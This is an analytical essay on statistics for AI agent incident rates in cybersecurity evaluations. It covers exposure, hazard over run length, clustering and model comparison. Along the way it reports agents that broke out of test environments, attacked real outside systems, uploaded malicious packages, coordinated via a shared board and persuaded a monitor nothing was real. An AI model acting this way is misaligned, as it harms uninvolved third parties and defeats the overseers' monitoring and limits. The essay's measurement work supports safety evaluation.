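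For an agent to harm an outsider during a test, three things have to happen. The environment must have a route to the outside, the agent must act on something out there, and the action must do harm. The probability of all three is:

marginal rate = P(environment open) × P(agent acts outside | open) × P(harm | agent acts outside)

The vertical bar means "given that". The marginal rate is the number of incidents per episode across the whole campaign, including episodes in which no incident was possible. Dropping the first factor leaves a conditional rate, the number of incidents per exposed episode.

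In AISI's test, the first factor was 1 by design. The second was about 10 in 122, if acting outside means acting against outsiders and not merely downloading tools. For the third, AISI found no harm in any of the ten runs, but with so few runs the one-sided upper limit is still 26 percent. AISI also wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's July count can't be split up this way because the number of open environments is unknown, and so is the number of agents that went outside without breaking into anything.

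The split matters most when something changes between campaigns. In the invented example below, a developer runs 100,000 episodes, finds that 1 percent of its environments were online by mistake, and then fixes nearly all of them. The agent is the same before and after the fix.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Open environments | 1,000 | 10 |
| Agent acts outside (5% of those) | 50 | 0.5 expected |
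| Incidents (20% of those) | 10 | 0.1 expected |
| Marginal rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Conditional rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The marginal rate falls a hundredfold, and outsiders are a hundred times safer, but the agent hasn't changed. The second campaign will probably have no incidents (the chance is about 90 percent), but with ten exposed episodes, that result would rule out only conditional rates above 26 percent. If the developer had also switched to a model ten times as prone to incidents, the marginal rate would still have fallen tenfold.

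Different people are responsible for each factor. Engineers control whether the network is open, training affects what the agent does with it, and the harm depends partly on how well outsiders defend themselves. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it investigated the models' behavior separately.

Agents can sometimes open the environment themselves. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown software flaw. In the Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. A less thorough agent might have spent hours in the same environment without getting online. It therefore seems best to classify an episode as open or closed by the state of the environment before the agent starts, and to count credentials the agent could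 find there as a route out. An escape from a closed environment then needs to be reported separately, because it doesn't fit the formula above.

Counting only the episodes in which an agent contacted the internet overstates the incident rate among episodes with internet access, because it leaves out the agents that had a connection and didn't use it. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by the 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access would give 1 in 2.3 million. But 9.2 million isn't the number of episodes with access, because a transcript can contain a web address without a connection, and an agent can have a connection that it never uses.

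### When is each rate the right one?

The marginal rate is the right one for the operational risk of running a campaign. A company whose database has been copied suffers the same harm whether a misconfigured network or a reckless model was to blame. A developer planning another 500,000 similar episodes can multiply that number by the marginal rate to get the number of victims to expect. It can do this without knowing which of its environments were open, and it presumably would have closed any it knew about.

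Harmless episodes dilute a marginal rate. A developer could halve its rate by adding enough offline math problems to double the total number of episodes, even though the number of break-ins would stay the same. The 1 in 120 million figure is very vulnerable to this objection. It is most useful as a check on the whole archive, because it supports the claim that break-ins were not common in some part of it that nobody had thought to search. It is nearly useless as a description of how Claude behaves in hacking exercises.

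A conditional rate is better for judging the model's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave when it has the opportunity. The rate doesn't fall when someone repairs a firewall or adds easy tasks, and evaluators can measure it without endangering anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated hacking scenarios in which a model could attack the software supply chain of people unrelated to its task. Another program simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. However badly the model behaves in such a test, the marginal rate of real harm is zero. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used the same kind of test before that model's release, when there were no real incidents to count.

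A conditional rate applies only to episodes that meet its condition. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted malicious code, with notes stating in many ways that the target was a real person and a section telling it not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12 percent, with an exact interval from 2.5 to 31 percent). That rate is alarming, but it is for a model that has already spent hours working towards an attack, and it doesn't estimate the rate for a model that has just read its instructions.

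A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation, so a conditional rate measured in one may not hold outside it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these restart experiments for that reason.

For a campaign like Anthropic's, it would be most useful to publish both rates and the number of exposed episodes that connects them. If a developer can't check every environment, it could inspect a random sample. Suppose it checked the environments of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs and found 20 open. About 2,800 runs would then have been exposed, and six affected runs would imply a conditional rate of about 1 in 470. Uncertainty about the 20 would widen the interval, but the estimate would be far more informative than one that assumes every run was exposed.

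### Episodes, hours, actions or tokens?

Even among exposed episodes, some offer much more opportunity for an incident than others. The Anthropic runs that went wrong took roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of AISI's most serious run that extends to 34.5 hours. A small debugging run may take only minutes, but a per-episode rate gives it the same weight as these long runs.

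Suppose an agent causes an average of one incident per 10,000 hours of work, and incidents are equally likely at any point in a run. A thousand half-hour episodes contain 500 agent-hours and would produce 0.05 incidents on average. A thousand 20-hour episodes contain 20,000 agent-hours and would produce two. The rate per episode is 40 times higher in the second set, although the rate per hour is the same.

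Dividing by agent-hours would solve this, but it requires the total length of all the episodes, including the uneventful ones. Multiplying 141,006 by the average length of the affected runs would probably overestimate that total, because long runs have more time to go wrong and are likely to be overrepresented among the incidents. The July rate would be one incident in 47,002 agent-hours if the average run lasted one hour, and one in 470,020 if it lasted ten.

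Hourly incident rates depend on how fast the model runs. If a developer doubles its model's speed, the agent does twice as much in an hour, and the hourly rate doubles with no change in behavior. Counting actions instead avoids this problem. The Mythos 5 run in the Anthropic incident contained 1,881 actions, and a faster model would have taken the same number in less time.

What counts as one action is a matter of judgment, though. AISI's 19 "actions" were whole episodes of conduct, such as a supply-chain attack, that could each take many messages. Dividing 19 by the 212,840 messages that Chaos Labs reports for AISI's 122 runs gives 1 in 11,202, which therefore means very little. One Mythos 5 run created 145 repositories on GitHub, and a different cataloguer might have counted each one as an action. A reader's summary of the technical report, posted in the comments on Schneier's *More Incidents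 of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), attributes seven of the 19 to a single run. AISI wrote that the 19 were not separate incidents.

Actions within a run also depend on one another. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder of what was in scope, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 percent if three turns had passed since. An agent that has started an attack tends to continue. Treating the 1,881 actions as independent would therefore overstate the evidence, for the same reason that counting the four Opus 4.7 episodes separately does.

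Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are easy to log, and their number tracks the cost of a run. AISI plots progress through a 32-step simulated network attack against total tokens used, and incidents could be plotted the same way. But a model that thinks longer before each step would look safer per token, even if it took the same actions.

The best denominator for what we want to know is the number of opportunities, the moments when an agent must choose whether to do the harmful thing. Anthropic came close to measuring a rate per opportunity when it replayed the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading its malicious package. The model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays. But someone has to decide which moments count as opportunities, and an analyst who finds them by working backwards from known incidents will get a rate that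 is much too high.

Episodes are still a sensible default denominator for a headline rate, because everyone logs them and they depend on one another less than the other units do. Reporting the total number of agent-hours beside the rate makes it much more useful.

### Risk that rises during a run

Dividing by hours assumes that each hour is as risky as the next. The hazard rate drops that assumption. It is the chance of a first incident in the next short stretch of time, given that none has happened yet, divided by the length of that stretch. If T is the time of the first incident in a run:

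h(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, for very small Δ

Adding up the hazard over the run gives the chance of an incident by time t:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−∫ h(u) du, from 0 to t)

If the hazard is constant and the risk of an incident during a run is small, that risk is the hazard multiplied by the length of the run. In hacking exercises the hazard probably isn't constant, because an agent that can solve its task as intended will do so and stop, while one that can't will run out of legitimate ideas and may try illegitimate ones.

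Several of the known cases occurred when agents were having trouble with the task they had been given. In the July report, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target before it found the real company, and that the research model began scanning the internet when it couldn't reach its own target. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. In another of its evaluations, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, AISI caught a model running code on an outside service to try to access the evaluation infrastructure. Difficulty doesn't explain every case, since some of the agents in the July test went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

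Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hazard is 1 in 100,000 per hour while the agent tries the intended route, and rises to 1 in 1,000 per hour when that route fails after eight hours. An eight-hour run then has a 1 in 12,500 chance of an incident, while a 24-hour run has a chance of about 1 in 63, which is about 200 times as high. An evaluator who measured the rate in eight-hour runs and multiplied by three would predict 1 in 4,200 for the 24-hour run, which is too low by a factor of 66.

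The estimated hazard for each hour is the number of incidents in that hour divided by the number of runs still going at that hour. If 100,000 runs start but only 200 last until hour 20, a single incident in the following hour suggests a hazard of about 1 in 200 for that hour, even though the rate per episode is 1 in 100,000. A hazard curve based on three or four incidents would be extremely rough. It would mainly be useful for showing how few long runs there were, and so how little we can learn about them from a large number of short ones.

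When the hazard is highest also depends on which event is being timed. Mythos 5 was online by action 30 of 1,881 and had decided to upload a malicious package by action 69. It then spent most of the run trying to register accounts, and published the package at around action 1,400. In this run, the hazard of deciding to attack was therefore highest early, while the hazard of harming an outsider came late. A limit of 1,000 actions would have prevented the break-in, but the model would still have spent more than 900 actions attempting it.

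## What if incidents are clustered or most episodes carry no risk?

The binomial and Poisson formulas assume that every exposed episode has the same chance of an incident and that no episode affects another. In real campaigns, incidents cluster because episodes share environments, software and sometimes messages, so a rate is more uncertain than its exact interval suggests. Most episodes may also be structural zeros, in which no incident was possible. This makes it hard to tell whether a low rate is due to the agent's good behavior or to a network that blocked incidents.

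### How incidents bunch together

All four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic had reported by September 2026 happened in environments built by Irregular, and four of the seven affected episodes were runs of the same exercise. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise. The machines were again online by mistake, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists 22 agent incidents, including two in which Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark acted on real systems during Irregular's exercises. An analyst who pooled the four developers' counts as independent evidence would largely be counting the same company's network faults four times.

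The Anthropic episodes didn't influence each other, since each involved a single instance of Claude working alone. Their failures were clustered because the episodes shared the same flaws. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, agents influenced each other through a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that the three researchers, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark about exploiting software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in.

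These agents installed software through the same package service, where they could see traces of one another's activity, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that a task no model had solved was 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. One agent set up the main board, and another found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them there. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after someone on the board reproduced a successful exploit. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

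Treating the 700 attackers as independent would give an exact interval of 649 to 754 for a repeat of the campaign, which is far too narrow. There might have been no attack at all if no agent had set up a board or found credentials. The 700 episodes were closer to one event than to 700, and one event gives an interval of 0.03 to 5.6 expected attacks per campaign. We can still learn from the 700 how large an attack can become once it starts, but not how often one starts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to testers who attack a model by hand, counting an expert's hundred probes as one trial when each is based on the replies to earlier ones.

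Dependence between agents also affects the chance that a campaign has any incidents. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outsider. If they act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 11.3 percent. Bouke points out that with dependence, we can only put limits on this figure. It could be as low as 0.01 percent, if the agents always attack together, or as high as 12 percent, if no two ever attack in the same campaign. Letting agents communicate may also change each agent's 1 in 10,000 chance, because they can share credentials and methods.

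Anthropic faced a similar problem within a single episode. It replayed the episode from shortly before its research model recognized a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would back off within 200 actions about 68 percent of the time. If a model that continues past the first ten actions always continues, the figure stays at 5.5 percent. Anthropic says it is unsure which is more likely.

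### How much information is left?

A pollster learns less about a city from ten interviews on one street than from ten spread across it, because neighbors tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this clustering, which Leslie Kish described in 1965, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models.

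Suppose that each environment contains m episodes and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, episodes in the same environment are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, either all of them have an incident or none does. The variance of the environment's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Writing v for the variance of one episode:

variance of the total = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

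The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would give an equally precise estimate of the rate.

Anthropic hasn't published how many environments its 141,006 episodes used. If there were 1,000 of equal size, with ρ = 0.05, then:

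design effect = 1 + (141 − 1) × 0.05 = 8

effective sample size = 141,006 / 8 ≈ 17,600

The standard error would be 2.8 times what the simple formula gives. Even a correlation of 0.05 increases it this much because each environment has so many episodes.

Real correlations can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation for agent incidents could be quite different and is hard to find out. Kaur examined nine public disclosures about frontier models and found that none reported the information about dependence that readers would need.

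Running more episodes in the same environments does little to increase the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.05, ten times as many episodes in the same 1,000 environments would raise it only from 17,600 to 19,700, and it would stay below 20,000 however many episodes were run there. Spreading the original 141,006 episodes over 10,000 environments would raise it to about 85,000. Anthropic reported a similar limit when it questioned Claude repeatedly at the same points in a transcript. The answers were so highly correlated, it wrote, that more samples from those points would hardly improve precision.

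The formula overestimates the effective sample size if some environments are much larger than others. In that case, m should be the average environment size weighted by number of episodes, which is larger than the simple average. If 100 of the 1,000 environments contained half of all the episodes, the effective sample size would fall to about 6,900.

### Models for bunched counts

Modeling the clustering directly is better than putting the effective sample size into the exact formulas in place of the number of episodes. Kaur advises against that substitution because the design effect describes variances, while an exact interval depends on the whole distribution of counts.

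The beta-binomial model gives each environment its own incident rate, drawn from a beta distribution with settings α and β. Within an environment, episodes are independent. The probability of k affected episodes out of m is:

P(X = k) = m! / (k! (m − k)!) × B(k + α, m − k + β) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, which any statistics package can calculate. The average rate is α/(α + β) and the correlation ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). The variance is the ordinary binomial variance multiplied by the design effect, so the model matches Kish's formula and also gives the probability of each count.

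The table shows how this affects a campaign of 141,006 episodes in 1,000 equal environments. The average rate is 1 in 47,002, so we expect three affected episodes.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of no incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 141,006 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 124,000 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 58,800 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 17,600 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 29 | 4,900 | 73% |

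With ρ at 0.05, a campaign has incidents in only 0.87 environments on average, but each affected environment averages 3.4 incidents. Many campaigns therefore have no incidents, and a few have a lot. If we had used 17,600 independent episodes instead, we would have estimated a 69 percent chance that a campaign has no incidents.

A campaign with no incidents is therefore weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. If episodes were independent, it would rule out incident rates above 1 in 47,000. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.05, it rules out only rates above about 1 in 13,700. The shortcut of applying the rule of three to 17,600 episodes gives a limit of 1 in 5,900, which is too pessimistic.

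The negative binomial model does the same job for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, so it suits campaigns that measure exposure in hours. Each environment's expected count is drawn from a gamma distribution with average μ. That distribution served earlier as a prior, where it described an analyst's uncertainty, but here it describes real differences between environments. The result is:

P(X = k) = Γ(k + r) / (k! Γ(r)) × (r / (r + μ))^r × (μ / (r + μ))^k

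The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions. The negative binomial has variance μ + μ²/r, compared with μ for the Poisson model. This excess variance is called overdispersion, and a small r means strong bunching. With the same mean and variance as the ρ = 0.05 row, the negative binomial gives a 41 percent chance of no incidents, so choosing it over the model in that row makes little difference.

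We can't determine from either model why the incidents clustered, because four runs that share a badly chosen company name can produce the same counts as one run that recruits three others. A developer can fix the first problem by changing the name, but would have to cut the channel between the agents to stop recruitment.

To fit these models, we also need enough data to estimate the amount of clustering. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered evaluations in which normal-approximation intervals failed, and used a Bayesian beta-binomial model instead. They drew many candidate values for the overall score and the strength of clustering from a prior, and weighted each candidate by how well it fit the data. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for this problem. Their priors would be a poor choice for rare incidents, because they make all overall scores from 0 to 1 equally likely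 and a within-cluster correlation of about 0.5 typical. With three incidents, the estimate would depend heavily on which priors we used instead.

### Why resampling whole environments fails

Another common approach is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole environments instead of single episodes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes one. The method works well if many environments have incidents but fails if only one does.

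Suppose that one environment out of 1,000 has all the incidents. Each resample draws 1,000 environments at random and may draw the same one several times. The chance of never drawing the affected one is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 = 0.368

About 37 percent of the resamples therefore contain no incidents. Another 37 percent contain the affected environment once, 18 percent contain it twice and 8 percent contain it three or more times. The resulting 95 percent range runs from zero to three times the observed rate. That range would be the same whether the affected environment had four incidents or 700, and almost the same with 100 environments as with a million.

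Both ends of that range are wrong. The true rate can't be zero, because an incident has happened. The upper end is too low, since the exact interval for a single event extends to 5.6 times the observed rate.

Clustered standard errors, like Miller's, also need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum, because the standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. Even a thousand clusters won't help much if only three of them contain incidents.

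It seems safer to count affected environments instead of incidents and calculate an exact interval for that count. The July incidents came from three different exercises, so the interval is still 0.62 to 8.77. If we count affected evaluation companies, we have only one event. The right choice depends on what we want to predict. Counting exercises makes sense if Anthropic plans to run new exercises with the same partners and the same kind of network. If it plans to hire new partners, the relevant count is one, because all three exercises involved the same partner.

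### Zero-inflated and hurdle models

Incidents may be clustered partly because Irregular's machines were online, while many of the other environments may have been properly sealed. The beta-binomial model can only describe a sealed environment as one with an extremely low incident rate, whereas a zero-inflated model treats it as a separate type with a rate of zero.

Diane Lambert introduced zero-inflated Poisson regression in 1992 to model manufacturing defects. Her idea was that a production line may sometimes be in a perfect state in which defects don't occur. For agents, let π be the share of environments in which an incident is impossible, and μ the expected number of incidents in each of the others. Then:

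P(X = 0) = π + (1 − π) × e^(−μ)

P(X = k) = (1 − π) × e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

An episode can have zero incidents because the environment was sealed, or because it was open and the agents happened to cause none. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) applies a model with both kinds of zero to near misses on the road. It multiplies the rate by each driver's exposure and lets both π and the rate depend on the driver's characteristics. An evaluator could do the same with episode length, the partner and the network settings.

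A hurdle model doesn't distinguish between types of zero. It has one probability, q, that an environment has any incidents, and a separate distribution for how many there are if it does:

P(X = 0) = 1 − q

P(X = k) = q × e^(−μ) × μ^k / (k! × (1 − e^(−μ))), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Dividing by 1 − e^(−μ) removes the zeros from the Poisson distribution. The hurdle model suits an attack that spreads, because starting it and recruiting others are different processes. For the Hugging Face incident, q would be the chance that a campaign produces an attack, and the distribution for k would describe how many agents join. A Poisson distribution would be too narrow for k, since it would predict nearly the same number of attackers every time.

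A large number of zeros alone doesn't justify using either model. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), which forecasts demand for airline seats, recommends first checking whether there are more zeros than an ordinary model predicts. At July's rate of one affected episode in 23,501, a Poisson model predicts that 141,000 of the 141,006 episodes will have no incident, which matches what Anthropic found. The zeros alone are therefore no evidence for or against sealed environments.

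The airline paper also recommends recording a canceled flight as zero exposure instead of using the model to infer why it sold no seats. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that an environment was sealed should leave it out of the conditional rate, and use zero-inflation only when nobody knows whether it was sealed.

An episode that looks like a structural zero, with no possibility of an incident, may still carry some risk. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (2025) gives peaceful demonstrations as an example of events that aren't expected to cause deaths, but a peaceful demonstration can turn violent. Similarly, an agent may find a way out of a network that its owner considered closed.

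### What the counts can't reveal

With one yes-or-no result per episode, no statistical model can separate the exposed share from the conditional rate. Let s be the share of episodes that were exposed and p the chance of an incident in an exposed episode. Every episode then has an incident with probability sp, as far as an analyst who can't see the exposure is concerned. The likelihood of x incidents in N episodes is proportional to:

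(sp)^x × (1 − sp)^(N − x)

The likelihood of the July count depends only on the product of two unknowns: the share of episodes exposed to the risk and p, the probability of an incident in an exposed episode. The count is equally likely whether every episode was exposed and p was 1 in 47,002, or 1 percent were exposed and p was 1 in 470. A larger campaign would estimate the product more precisely but would not help separate the two unknowns.

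Grouping the episodes by environment may not solve the problem, although environments with two or more incidents do provide information about μ. Suppose again that there were 1,000 equal environments. In July, three of them had affected episodes, with counts of four, one and one. These three average two affected episodes each, which a zero-inflated Poisson model can match only if μ is about 1.59. At that value, 80 percent of exposed environments would have at least one affected episode. The estimated number of exposed environments is therefore 3/0.80, or about 3.8 of the 1,000.

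But this estimate depends almost entirely on one exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. It also assumes that all exposed environments have the same rate. A negative binomial model fits slightly better (its likelihood is 1.5 times as high), and it assumes that all 1,000 environments were exposed but some were far riskier than others. So the six episodes are compatible with either a network that was almost completely sealed or one that was open everywhere.

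The missing information has to come from a source other than the incident counts, such as a configuration audit that checks whether each environment had a route to the internet. If an audit of 1,000 random episodes finds 20 with a route, as in the earlier example, the exact 95 percent interval for the exposed share is 1.2 to 3.1 percent, or about 1,700 to 4,300 of the 141,006 episodes. Combining this interval with the one for three incidents gives an incident rate among exposed episodes of between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 200. This range covers the true rate at least 90 percent of the time, because each of the two intervals can miss. Most of its width comes from having only three incidents, so auditing more episodes would narrow the range only slightly.

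An audit can also be wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its agents got out through a flaw in the package service that was supposed to limit their access. An audit of the intended settings would have classified those episodes as closed. Network logs would have shown the connections, but they would not show an open route that no agent tried. The most reliable check is probably to attempt a connection from inside each environment and compare the result with the logs.

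Test designers can avoid the problem by having the test record whether the agent was exposed to each hazard. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted misleading messages and other hazards in simulated apps and logged whether each planted text reached the agent. With that log, researchers can tell an agent that ignored a message from one that never saw it.

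Logs of blocked attempts are even more useful. Bouke splits the chance of an escape into the chance that an agent attempts something out of bounds, a, and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed, b. Successful attempts then occur with probability ab and blocked ones with probability a(1 − b). An evaluator who records both can estimate a from the share of runs with an attempt and b from the share of attempts that succeed. In one evaluation that Bouke examined, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so the estimates are 92 percent for a and 13 percent for b. Counting only successes would have given the product ab, 12 percent, but neither a nor b separately.

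An episode with no chance of harm can therefore still provide evidence about the agent. A sealed environment is a structural zero for break-ins but not for attempted break-ins, so logging what the firewall blocks can make thousands of otherwise uninformative episodes useful. However, the agent may behave differently if it notices that it is sealed in, and Bouke cautions that *a* depends partly on what the environment offers. Few evaluators currently collect this evidence. Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, only 11 had a scored record that separated blocked attempts from successful ones.

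### What can three, thirty or three hundred incidents support?

Evidence about clustering comes mostly from pairs of incidents in the same environment. If x incidents fell at random into K equal environments, we would expect about x²/(2K) such pairs, so ten times as many incidents would give about a hundred times as many pairs. The table assumes 1,000 environments and uses the negative binomial model for the clustered cases.

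| Incidents | Pairs with no clustering | Pairs with mild clustering (r = 1) | Pairs with strong clustering (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 300 | 45 | 90 | 495 |

With three incidents, there will probably be no pairs at any of these levels of clustering. (Pairs would be common only if clustering were much stronger, as in the earlier example with ρ = 0.05.) An analyst can estimate only one rate, with an exact interval. If a pair does appear, it is good evidence of clustering but a very poor guide to its strength.

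Thirty incidents are enough to tell strong clustering from none, but mild clustering is easy to miss. A negative binomial or beta-binomial model with a single clustering parameter for the whole campaign is reasonable, though the interval for that parameter will probably be wide. There are too few incidents to estimate clustering separately for each partner or model.

With three hundred incidents, an analyst can measure even mild clustering and add a few predictors, such as the model, the evaluation partner and the episode length. A common rule of thumb allows about one predictor per ten events. A zero-inflated model also becomes practical if network logs show the exposure for at least some episodes. Without logs, the analyst can't determine the exposed share from yes-or-no results, even with three hundred incidents.

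All of this assumes the incidents are spread over many environments. If 300 agents were recruited through one message board, they would count as one event when estimating how often attacks start.

If fewer than about ten environments are affected, or if nobody recorded exposure, a sensitivity table is better than a fitted model. In these cases, a fitted model's estimate of the exposed share or the clustering will mostly reflect the choice of model, like the estimate of 3.8 exposed environments above. A sensitivity table shows how the answer changes with each assumption. The table below gives 95% intervals for the conditional rate in Anthropic's July campaign. The last column treats the misunderstanding with Irregular as a single event that would always cause three incidents.

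| Share of episodes exposed | Three independent incidents | One event causing three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1.9 million to 1 in 8,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 22,800 to 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 840 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,280 to 1 in 160 | 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 84 |

The intervals in the middle column are probably too narrow, because the incidents had a common cause. Those in the last column are probably too wide, because three different models went wrong in three exercises once they were online. The rate changes a hundredfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and an audit would show which row applies.

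## Can incident rates be compared between model versions?

Anthropic's July incidents involved three models, and only the newest stopped when it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison and that it would need to do more testing. The caution was justified, because if only one of three models stops and age has no effect, there is still a one-in-three chance that it will be the newest.

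The incidents don't show that newer models have lower incident rates. Each model had one incident, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 141,006 episodes each model ran. If Opus 4.7, the oldest model, ran 100,000 of them and the internal research model, the newest, ran 5,000, the newest model's estimated rate would be 20 times the oldest's. If those counts were swapped, it would be one twentieth.

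The newest model looked best in July because it stopped, but that may have been mostly luck. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of Anthropic's later replays. Still, the model responded to evidence. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company with a fictitious one, and it always did when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

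Some evidence still supports the July ordering. When Anthropic started other models from the same point, Mythos 5 backed off less than 1 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. However, both were continuing another model's work, which may have affected their behavior.

The incident that Anthropic found in August fits the trend less well. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which is older than the other three models. After accidentally cutting off its own target, the model tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the quit command was misconfigured, and it went on to break into a third party's system. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to quit, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Whether a model stops therefore depends partly on whether it has a working way to quit.

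### What changes along with the model

Developers rarely hold everything else fixed when they test a new version. Any of these changes could raise or lower the number of incidents without any change in the model's tendencies:

- Task mix: new versions often run on newer and harder tasks. Developers also repair old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a flaw in an outside partner's sandbox (a sealed-off test machine). Fable 5.1 exploited it in one of thousands of trials. The partner had fixed it before Opus 5 was tested, so we can't tell what Opus 5 would have done.
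- Run length: longer runs give an agent more time to go wrong. When Anthropic tracked how often models in training reasoned about their graders, it analyzed short and long episodes separately because episode lengths were shifting.
- Prompts: a sentence about which systems are in scope, or about how to quit, can change the outcome. Anthropic thought that Fable 5.1 might misrepresent users' wishes to its helper agents slightly more often than Mythos 5, but said that changed instructions and safeguards might be the reason.
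- Safeguards: Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox. They should reduce the number of break-ins even if models probe as often as before.
- Monitoring: one of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. A count based on that monitor would make Mythos 5 look too safe.
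- Number of runs: at the same rate, a version with more runs will have more incidents.

Dividing by the number of episodes corrects only for the number of runs. The other changes need a better comparison, or a better experiment.

### When the pooled rate points the wrong way

A change in task mix can reverse which of two versions appears to have the higher incident rate. In this invented example, a developer tests an older version mostly on short exercises and a newer one mostly on long exercises, which are riskier.

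| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises | 9 in 90,000 (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 20,000 |
| Long exercises | 10 in 10,000 (1 in 1,000) | 40 in 80,000 (1 in 2,000) |
| Pooled | 19 in 100,000 (1 in 5,263) | 41 in 100,000 (1 in 2,439) |

The newer version has half the incident rate of the older one in each suite, but its pooled rate is more than twice as high. This is Simpson's paradox. Each pooled rate is correct for its own campaign, but comparing them mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the tasks.

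Direct standardization applies the same task mix to both versions. The analyst chooses a weight w for each suite, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates:

standardized rate = Σ (over suites) w × incidents in the suite / episodes in the suite

With the older version's mix of 90 percent short exercises and 10 percent long ones, the standardized rates are 1 in 5,263 for the older version and 1 in 10,526 for the newer. With the newer version's mix, they are 1 in 1,220 and 1 in 2,439. The newer version's rate is half the older version's with either mix because it is half in both suites. If the newer version were better in one suite and worse in the other, the choice of weights could decide which version looked safer, so the analyst should choose them before seeing the results.

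Standardization can also give a lot of weight to very little data. With the older version's mix, 90% of the weight falls on the short exercises, where the newer version had only one incident. That incident accounts for 97% of the variance of the newer version's standardized rate. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.18 to 1.4, so the newer version could plausibly be worse.

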